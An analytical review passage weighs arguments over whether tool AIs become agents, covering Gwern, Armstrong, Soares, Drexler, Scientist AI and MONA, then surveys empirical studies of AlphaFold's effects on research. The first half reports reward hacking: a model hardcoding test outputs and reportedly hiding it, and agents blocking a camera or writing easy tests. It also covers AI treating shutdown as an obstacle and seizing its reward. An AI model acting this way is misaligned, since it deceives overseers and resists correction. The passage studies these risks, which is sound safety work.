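The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen took the point about delay further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes two separate claims. The economic claim is that agents are more useful because they don't have to wait for people. Gwern supports it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes a share *h* of the time for a piece of work, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, then

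overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the machine improves. Once the machine's half is nine times faster, the person accounts for 90% of the remaining time. The person's share of the cost also grows if, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year.

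Gwern offers a complete example in "advanced chess", where players may consult programs during the game. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution shrank largely to preparing openings.

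Laboratory science is different because its experiments are slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can easily check each candidate. Suppose an experiment takes 21 days and a scientist needs one more day to choose the next. Replacing her with an agent that chooses instantly shortens the cycle from 22 days to 21, less than 5%. If robots cut the experiment to one day, replacing her would halve the cycle from two days to one.

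The economic claim is therefore strong in trading, where a one-second delay matters, and much weaker in most laboratories today. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. This doesn't imply that a patient user with a good tool would get a worse answer.

### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also claims that agents will become more intelligent than tools, and offers a short proof. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so the set of possible agents includes every possible tool, and the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. The proof is valid but of limited use to a developer, because it compares the best possible systems. A developer has a fixed budget, and computing used to try out actions isn't available for learning to predict. Gwern includes a condition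 of this kind by requiring that the agent have enough data to learn when not to act.

The essay's better argument is about how systems learn. A program can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. In statistics, designs that focus on the quantities hardest to estimate can be at least 50% more efficient than those that divide effort evenly.

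Using earlier results to choose the next test can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For example, a biologist has 1,024 doses of a drug in order of strength, knows that the strongest works, and wants the weakest that does. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs 1,023. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and needs only ten. She can follow this rule herself or use a few lines of code that only pick the next test. The gain comes from choosing data well, which doesn't require a system with long-term goals. Zitnik describes an arrangement in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

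AlphaFold is the best counterexample to the claim that a tool must be less intelligent than an agent. It learned from fixed data and ran no experiments. Gwern could answer that its network uses attention, a mechanism for focusing on parts of an input, which Gwern's essay counts as an action inside the computation. But nearly every modern AI system is partly an agent by that definition, so the word no longer distinguishes the systems that worried Karnofsky.

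DeepMind's Go programs are better evidence for Gwern's argument. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A program can play millions of Go games and learn each result immediately, but nobody can measure millions of proteins that quickly.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents are likely to specialise. He argued that training a large model to predict fixed data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, though he didn't deny that agents are useful or that developers would build them. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing behind GPT-3.5, the model in the first version of ChatGPT, had gone into predicting text. He compared the resulting model to a forklift and said it needed only a light adapter to become a chatbot.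 Gwern's view is closer to Barak's than it first appears, since Gwern's essay calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

Barak's figure is out of date for some models. In July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the initial training on text. Reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained on fixed data, though, so the amount of computing used in each stage doesn't measure how much that stage contributes to the final ability.

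*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, places Universal AI, a theory developed by co-author Marcus Hutter, at the endpoint of machine intelligence. The theory's ideal agent, AIXI, combines a predictor and a planner. The predictor forecasts what will happen by weighing every computable explanation of past data, giving simpler ones more weight. The planner then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Removing the planner leaves an ideal predictor, so perfect prediction from given data doesn't require a goal, at least with unlimited computing.

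As Gwern argues, the planner can improve the data by acting, but acting also makes it dangerous. Yudkowsky recalls that Hutter came to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

### The best plan a tool could offer

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool could lead its users to create an agent. If someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more intelligent the tool is, the better this plan becomes. This step needn't be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

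Readers objected that a person who asks Google Maps for directions to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to do one finite task and stop would not create an agent that keeps acting. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He is right, but someone still has to carry out the plan, and they can refuse if they understand what it would do. Armstrong agreed that the real question was how far his toy example applies to the world.

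AlphaFold can't make such a suggestion because its output is a set of atomic positions. The argument requires a system that can plan across many fields and include itself in those plans as a means to the goal. A chatbot is such a system, and it may well recommend an AI agent to someone who asks how to keep up with email.

Engineers built the loops that turned language models into agents because they wanted the work done, not because the models recommended it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists announcements in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI promoted agents in 2025, and explains that customers and investors wanted them. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers combined existing models into a system that goes from an idea to a finished scientific paper. One of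 the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025.

### Persistence and long tasks

Soares, who works at MIRI, has a different reason to expect capable systems to become agents. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he defines wanting by behaviour alone, so a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

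Long tasks in the real world bring surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would fail, so the systems that succeed will be those that keep returning to the same target. Soares adds, though he admits he offers less argument for this, that the target may not be the one the developers trained for. Similarly, evolution gave people desires that led them to have children, but people then invented birth control. He also warns that a system skilled at getting past obstacles may treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

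Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards attempts that recover from mistakes, which fits the claim about persistence. Some direct evidence comes from *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), which used simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability to predict how well agents do on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at most things, so even unrelated abilities could be correlated. The tests also measure whether a system adapts during a task, not whether it has a goal that continues afterwards.

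AlphaFold can save months of laboratory work with a single operation. This shows that a long task does not always require persistence. A task can be long because it takes a person a lot of work, or because the world keeps changing while the work goes on. Soares's argument applies only to tasks of the second type, such as running a company.

Even on those tasks, the goal may be outside the model. If a scaffold repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards some result, the whole system behaves as Soares describes, but it stops pursuing that result if someone deletes the prompt.

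*Aren't AIs just tools?* describes a case that is harder to explain this way. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that simply returned the values the tests expected, and users reported that it hid some of this. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked it to cheat, but training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. This supports Soares's warning that a system may pursue something other than what people ask for, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal that lasted beyond the task.

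A reviewer of Soares's post suggests three ways people could be safe even if he is right. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals. Developers might build it to be persistent without working against people. Or they might avoid building systems that carry out long tasks alone. Researchers have proposed several designs based on the last two suggestions, aiming to keep most of the capability.

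### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which developers train separate systems for bounded tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part. Each system does its task with limited time and resources, and other services then use the result. One service might propose several designs, another estimate their costs and a third look for flaws, before a person chooses. Developing a new service is itself a bounded task, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could eventually do everything expected of an AGI.

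Long-term goals have little opportunity to form in this design because developers judge each service only on its own task, and the service stops once it delivers the result. Services that check one another also share no purpose that would lead them to cover up each other's errors.

Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, and Drexler offered it partly as a forecast of how AI would develop. Software companies do now use AI for enormous numbers of short, bounded jobs. But many of these jobs go to the same few general models, which weakens the checks between services because a model that reviews its own design may repeat the mistake it made when proposing it.

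The main objection is that somebody has to join the services together. If people do it, they cause the delays that Gwern describes. A single system that learned the whole job might also coordinate the steps better than a collection of specialists could. And a developer could automate the choice of which service to call next. If software makes that choice in a loop, the collection becomes an agent, even if every part is still a tool. Drexler accepted that people could build agents from services, but argued that they could get the benefits without doing so.

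### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio then founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. It is designing Scientist AI to be as intelligent as possible while limiting its goal-directedness and means to act.

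*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software first rewrites the training data to separate facts from what people say. If a company's press release states that a drug works, the software records that the company said so on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts. The system therefore learns to explain what people write, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue it and may pick up human drives in the process.

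Next, developers train a predictor to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the data. One possible explanation of the press release is that the drug works, and the predictor always has to account for it. Finally, a separate program decides whether to release an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of specified harms compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

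The main protection against the predictor developing goals is a rule that developers may never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people receive its answers. They can record those events and include them in later training data, but only as more facts for the predictor to explain. A chatbot trained on approval, by contrast, is rewarded for influencing the reader.

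Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, a network's settings are random. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either quantity. The researchers expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger consistently over many questions. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training favours such a pattern. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker if training hardly penalises the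 harmful errors.

So far, Scientist AI is a formal argument, with experiments proposed to test its assumptions. The 2026 paper lists what the rewriting software has to do but gives no finished algorithm for it. This is a serious gap because the rest of the design depends on that step. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started with $30 million. Bengio said at the time that the plan was to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

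An obvious objection is that competitors' agents, which can run experiments and adapt as they go, would soon overtake a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues answer that the ability to act can go into separate code that people can inspect, while the predictor stays disinterested. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor first estimates the benefits and harms. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the idea of a system without agents.

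A user could easily turn Scientist AI's predictor into an agent. The user's program would list some possible actions, ask how likely each is to lead to the user's goal, carry out the best one, add the result to the next question and repeat. This is Karnofsky's tool, except that the program carries out the best action instead of displaying it. The safety check might block some harmful actions, but a user who controls the code can remove it. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions itself. Scientist AI therefore protects against goals that nobody intended, but does little to stop a user from giving it one.

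### Approval in place of later reward

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", starts from an agent and changes how it learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *t* gets credit for all the reward that follows:

credit = *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + *r*(*t*+2) + …

An early action that makes it possible to cheat later therefore earns credit for the cheating. In MONA, the action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement, *a*(*t*), of how useful the step looks for the future:

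credit = *r*(*t*) + *a*(*t*).

The system can still work towards distant results, but it relies on the overseer's foresight. Training rewards it for preparing a trick over several steps only if the overseer approves of the preparation.

The experiments on MONA used small settings, with automated judgements in place of human approval. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, but training with MONA didn't. In another, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It learned to block the camera and push in more boxes under ordinary training, but pushed in only one when trained with MONA. These experiments show that the method can prevent particular tricks, but not yet that it works on tasks lasting days.

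MONA's main drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies if the overseer doesn't see their value. Human commentators at first thought one of AlphaGo's most famous moves against Lee Sedol was a mistake, and an overseer who agreed with them would have given it a low score. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A MONA system already acts in a loop, so no one has to add one. A developer who wanted it to pursue long-term reward could go back to the ordinary formula and train it further.

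### Which results need an agent

People have turned language models into agents, which shows that general tools can be made into agents. People's preference for agents over tools varies with how harmful delays and mistakes would be. Whether tools can achieve the same results as agents depends on what counts as a result.

None of these arguments shows that a tool can't produce an answer that people can test, such as a protein structure or a mathematical proof. Gwern's argument implies that a system that chooses its own data may find such an answer sooner, especially where feedback is easy to get. But when the goal is to maintain a state that needs corrections faster than a person can make them, as with stability control in a car, advice is useless and the system has to act.

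Long projects such as developing a drug or a large program fall in between. People with good tools could carry them out, but would need more time and labour than agents of equal ability, and nobody has measured how much more. The difference might be small if most of the project's time is spent waiting for clinical trials, and very large if all the work is writing and testing code.

None of the three designs makes it difficult to build an agent on purpose. A company that wanted its general model to remain a tool would therefore have to control how people use it. It could run the model on its own servers and refuse customers whose programs act on its answers automatically, though this is hard to tell apart from ordinary heavy use. It would lose this control if it published the model for anyone to download.

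## How AlphaFold works and what it has changed

In July 2021, Google DeepMind publicly released the code for AlphaFold 2. The program can only return predicted structures, so it remains a tool even when an agent uses it. Scientists have now used it long enough for economists to measure some of its effects.

### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred, which are small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Inside the cell, the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does, because other molecules can bind to it only where they fit.

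Biologists can cheaply work out the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but finding its shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a laboratory has to make and purify the protein, grow it into crystals, fire X-rays at them and reconstruct the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure takes months to years and costs around $100,000 or more. Public databases contain the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but laboratories have determined the structures of less than 0.1% of them.

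The protein-folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. A program can't try every shape because there are too many, as the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969. By one version of his calculation, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Testing 10^13 of them every second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Mohnen and Gans (2026) add in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that even with the right shape among the candidates, no formula could reliably tell it apart from the many wrong ones that scored almost as well.

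### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 gets round both obstacles by learning from evolution and from structures that laboratories have measured. Given a sequence, it searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up position by position. The alignment contains clues about which parts of the folded chain touch. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often damages the protein unless a mutation in the other compensates. Suppose that position 20 has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one in most species, and that both charges are reversed in the rest. The two positions probably touch, even though they are 65 places apart. The program can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a template, but it predicts nearly as well without one.

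A neural network then processes the alignment together with a table that has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a chain of 300. Each entry is a set of numbers that encodes how the two positions might lie relative to each other. The network revises the table and its interpretation of the alignment dozens of times, using each to improve the other. It also checks pairs against one another. If A lies 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B lies 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. If the table implies that they are 20 apart, at least one of the three estimates is wrong, and the network's design makes this kind of correction easy to learn.

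Another part of the network turns the table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, shifts and rotates the pieces into place, and then positions the remaining atoms. The program feeds this draft back to the beginning and normally repeats the process three times.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its coordinates. Users can generally rely on the positions of both the chain's backbone and its side branches when the score is above 90, and on the backbone alone when it is between 70 and 90. A stretch of the protein that scores below 50 often has no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how accurately the program has placed different parts of the protein relative to one another. Biologists can therefore use the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the rest.

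The network learned this from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had released by the end of April 2018. For each one, the training software compared the prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error. The developers also ran the system on proteins whose structures nobody had measured, and added the predictions with the highest confidence scores to the training data.

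AlphaFold 2 mainly predicts the shape of a single protein chain in its usual state. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the randomness to produce a structure.

### What DeepMind could build on

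DeepMind's researchers designed the network, but they relied on a large public archive, a precisely stated goal and a blind test of success, all of which existed before they started.

AlphaFold could not have been trained without measured structures to compare its predictions with. Biologists have collected these structures in the Protein Data Bank since the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish a paper about it. They have now deposited around 130,000 unique protein structures. At $100,000 each, these would have cost $13 billion, though that figure may leave out much of the cost of failed attempts. Mohnen and Gans report that fewer than 3% of the proteins selected in an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 ever led to a deposited structure. Most laboratories did this work to answer their own biological questions, and probably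 few expected their structures to become training data for AI.

AlphaFold 2 solved the part of structural biology that was easiest to state, though it had gone unsolved for half a century. The goal was precise because the input is a protein's sequence, the output is a set of coordinates, and software can calculate the error. Researchers could not state as precisely the questions of how a protein changes shape as it works or how it combines with other molecules, and they mostly studied these by experiment.

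The blind test is a contest called CASP, which computational biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, competing teams submit predictions, and assessors compare the two. The main score is

score = (*P*1 + *P*2 + *P*4 + *P*8) / 4,

where *P*1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their measured positions after the assessors lay one structure over the other, *P*2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If a prediction places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores about 84. The assessors treat 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

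According to Hill and Stein, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 shocked many in the field by scoring nearly 90 in 2020. Because the answers were secret, DeepMind couldn't have tuned its method to them, and sceptics couldn't dismiss the result as a selection of lucky examples.

These conditions did not guarantee success. Progress was slow for more than twenty years, even though the goal and the test were in place and the archive was already large. During that time the archive kept growing, cheap DNA sequencing supplied far more related sequences to compare, and neural networks and computer chips improved. The conditions also come from a single success, so we would have to look well beyond proteins to learn whether all three are necessary and how many other scientific problems meet them.

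### Experiments continued

In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory released a free online database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later, they expanded it to more than 200 million. If these predictions had replaced laboratory work, the number of new experimental structures should have fallen.

Hill and Stein checked whether researchers deposited fewer structures after AlphaFold's release. They studied 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out coronavirus proteins and large batches of near-identical structures. The rate of deposits stayed the same or rose slightly. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. Researchers also hadn't clearly moved to proteins that AlphaFold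 predicts badly. The average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by only one point, which is small when scores typically differ by more than ten.

Structural biologists have probably carried on with experiments because predictions don't supply everything an experiment does. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with about 100 experimental structures and found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. An experiment can also capture a protein in a particular situation, such as while a drug is attached to it. A weaker explanation, which may still be partly true, is that experiments are what structural biologists know how to do, and many of them have tenure. As evidence against it, Hill and Stein point out that leading journals still publish the results, though the referees belong to the same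 profession.

The clearest evidence that AlphaFold helps experimenters comes from one step in X-ray crystallography. The detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both to calculate a structure. They usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to the data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. Of the researchers who used the method on proteins without a solved relative and reported their starting model, more than half began with an AlphaFold prediction, though they still had to run the experiment and adjust the model to its data.

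Researchers have adopted AlphaFold quickly. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) find in their preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 38.7% of the structures determined by cryo-electron microscopy in 2024 and 20.2% of those determined by X-ray crystallography. The crystal structures in these papers fit their data less well on average, but the difference disappears once Sun and colleagues adjust for the quality of the raw data, so scientists seem to be using AlphaFold on harder cases.

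Studies of individual scientists report larger effects. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate than a baseline group of other structural biologists. Their publication rate rose by only 2.5%. The study matched researchers with similar earlier careers but couldn't account for their plans. A laboratory about to take on several new proteins has more reason to adopt AlphaFold, and would have submitted more structures anyway.

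Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in results like these. The executive summary of Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study names no funder. Mohnen and Gans report funding from a Canadian research council, and Sun and colleagues declare no competing interests. But the other three papers all thank Juan Mateos-Garcia, whom Mohnen and Gans list as affiliated with Google DeepMind. Thanking someone for comments is not evidence of funding, but the researchers who study AlphaFold's effects are in regular contact with the company that made it.

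### More structures of familiar proteins

Gans, the economist who objected to promoting pro-worker AI, and Myra Mohnen reached a different view of the experiments. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. Almost every protein received a prediction, so they had no group without predictions to use as a comparison. Instead, they compared proteins by coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a score of at least 70. If 240 out of 300 amino acids reach that score, coverage is 0.8. They tested whether deposits after 2021 rose more for proteins with high coverage, allowing for differences in length, earlier research, links to disease and several other characteristics.

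Their estimates have the form

increase = exp(*β* × difference in coverage) − 1,

with *β* at about 0.34 for all deposits. A fully covered protein therefore gained 41% more deposits than one with no coverage. For follow-up deposits, which are new structures of proteins that someone had already solved, the figure is 64%. But hardly any proteins have zero coverage, and the average is 0.87. The more realistic comparison is between the best- and worst-covered quarters of proteins, where the difference in coverage is 0.39. It gives increases of 14% and 21%.

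These percentages compare proteins with one another, so they don't mean that the world's laboratories produced 41% more structures. The percentages are compatible with the nearly flat total that Hill and Stein found if effort moved from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Before adjustment, however, total deposits rose most for proteins with low coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this largely to cryo-electron microscopy, which spread for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold and suits large proteins that AlphaFold predicts less well. If their adjustments miss part of that trend, the estimates will be wrong.

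The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase. For a fully covered protein, the estimated yearly chance of getting a first structure was 31% lower than the usual 0.2%. Mohnen and Gans also found a decline when they repeated the test as if AlphaFold had appeared in 2016, so part of this fall began before the release. The proteins that laboratories did solve for the first time were more often close relatives of proteins already solved.

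The content of the deposits also changed. Follow-up structures that show a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule nearly doubled for fully covered proteins. Structures with a new fold fell by 62%, and first structures from a protein family fell by 49%.

Later AI systems will learn from the structures that laboratories deposit now. AlphaFold makes it cheaper to study familiar proteins in detail, but a future model may learn most from a protein very different from these. The laboratory that solves such a protein's structure gets little of that benefit, so it has too little reason to try. Mohnen and Gans suggest that public consortia, grants or AI developers could pay for these structures. Without such funding, AlphaFold could narrow the range of proteins added to the kind of archive it was trained on.

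### Whether research moved to less-known proteins

Hill and Stein found evidence of the opposite in other kinds of research. When AlphaFold appeared, only about 8% of the proteins in a leading curated database had an experimental structure. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the rest it was the first structural information specific to them. Hill and Stein therefore compared how the number of papers on each group changed between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that report structures.

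If the yearly number of papers on solved proteins grew from 1,000 to 1,100, and the number on unsolved proteins grew from 100 to 134, the relative increase would be 1.34/1.10 − 1, or 22%. The actual estimates range from 16% to 25%, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted, and reach 35% to 40% for 2024. If proteins with a solved relative also count as solved, the estimates fall to between 7% and 17%. Because these figures are relative, some of the increase may come from attention shifting away from solved proteins.

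One paper in the data gives an example of this. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. Pauli's team inferred from this that Tmem81 forms a complex with two other sperm proteins and that this complex recognises Bouncer. They used the prediction to decide which experiment was worth doing, and confirmed the idea in the laboratory.

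Citations give weaker support than Hill and Stein suggest. Papers on unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, but only about 2% of all protein papers in 2024 cite it. If the 35% increase is right, it accounts for about a quarter of that year's papers on unsolved proteins, yet at most about 3% of the papers on those proteins cite AlphaFold. Many researchers may have used predictions without citing them, or built on other work that did. Part of the increase may also have another cause.

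Sun and colleagues examined how experiments and papers changed after AlphaFold's release. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group of closely related proteins before the preceding year. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after the release and was 4.4 points above its earlier trend by late 2024. Among biomedical papers that use structural knowledge, the share about genes that lacked an experimental structure was 5.6 points above its earlier trend by 2025. The researchers acknowledge that laboratories reopening after the pandemic and other AI models from the same years could have contributed to these changes.

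| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Less-known proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers, except reports of structures | Proteins without and with an earlier structure | More research, relative to the others |
| Mohnen and Gans | Experimental structures | Well-predicted and badly predicted proteins | No increase in first structures |
| Sun and colleagues | Experimental structures and papers | Years after 2021 and the earlier trend | Long decline in the novel share stopped |
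| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Structures, papers and patents | Researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 and others | More unique structures |

Hill and Stein count publications while Mohnen and Gans count experiments, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. A cell biologist with a predicted structure can study an unfamiliar protein before anyone has determined its structure experimentally. The number of papers about such proteins can therefore increase even if the number of first experimental structures does not. AlphaFold may even make the first experiment less attractive, because researchers already have a prediction they can use.

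This explanation doesn't cover Sun and colleagues, who also count experiments, but they use a different benchmark. If the novel share stayed at 60% when the old trend would have taken it down to 55.6%, a study looking for a rise would find none, while a study that extends the old trend would find a gain of 4.4 points. That gain is real only if the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans also leave out proteins that entered their database after 2016, and some of these may be among the most novel.

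Sun and colleagues find that the decline stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, but Mohnen and Gans estimate that first structures became less likely for these same proteins. These findings conflict, and until someone runs both methods on the same data, the safest reading is that AlphaFold drew other biologists towards neglected proteins, while its effect on which proteins laboratories solve first is uncertain.

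### No drugs yet

Much of the early excitement about AlphaFold concerned medicine. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and chemists can search for a suitable molecule more efficiently if they know the protein's shape. Hill and Stein checked a public database of experiments that test whether candidate molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no significant shift up to 2024 towards proteins that had lacked a known structure. The margin of error is wide, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

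A structure may not be enough to start a drug project. Chemists also need to know what the protein does in a disease. Researchers had shown that HIV needs a certain enzyme before others determined the enzyme's structure in 1989, and a drug that blocks it won approval in 1995. For most newly predicted proteins, nobody has done that earlier biological work. Hill and Stein think this explanation is more likely than the alternative, that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. According to an American research programme, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. Papers linking newly predicted proteins to disease have increased, so drug research may follow.

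Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report a more favourable sign: papers linked to AlphaFold 2 are twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles. But they found no such increase for the researchers who use AlphaFold 2, so the papers may simply have been on more medical topics.

Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021, is the most direct attempt to turn the technology into medicines. It develops its own treatments for cancer and immune disorders and works with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, a profile written after May 2026, states that no one had yet received one of the company's drugs and that it expected to begin human trials by the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced positive preclinical results but still described its first programmes as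 on their way to clinical trials.

The same announcement disclosed $5 billion in new funding, bringing the total to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the company's two rounds this year were the largest in biotechnology. These sums reflect investors' optimism, but there are no clinical results yet to compare their expectations with.

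The absence of a drug is not evidence of failure either, because drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years. A company that started in late 2021 could be on schedule with a first approval between 2031 and 2036. Its drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which better predictions of protein structure do little to shorten.

Isomorphic Labs has moved beyond AlphaFold. In February 2026 it claimed that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules fit proteins. The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated this result. The engine also estimates how tightly a molecule binds. The company now combines these models with its own AI agents. If its drugs succeed, they will be evidence for a mixture of narrow tools and agents, so supporters of either approach could cite them.

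### How far AlphaFold complements scientists

None of these studies measures jobs or pay, so the evidence that AlphaFold complements biologists' labour is indirect. Laboratories kept up their output of experimental structures, used predictions to solve proteins that had been difficult, and probably did more detailed work on familiar ones. Other biologists wrote more about proteins they had neglected. These findings are consistent with a tool that automates one task and makes the rest of the job more productive, and it would be surprising if AlphaFold had already put many experimenters out of work.

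A tool that helps a profession as a whole can still change which of its members are in demand. The scientists most exposed to replacement by AlphaFold were those developing rival prediction methods. Hill and Stein cite Gabriel Cavalli's finding that prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. They also cite Zhuo Yu's findings that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold 2, and that the citation gap between more- and less-cited researchers widened.

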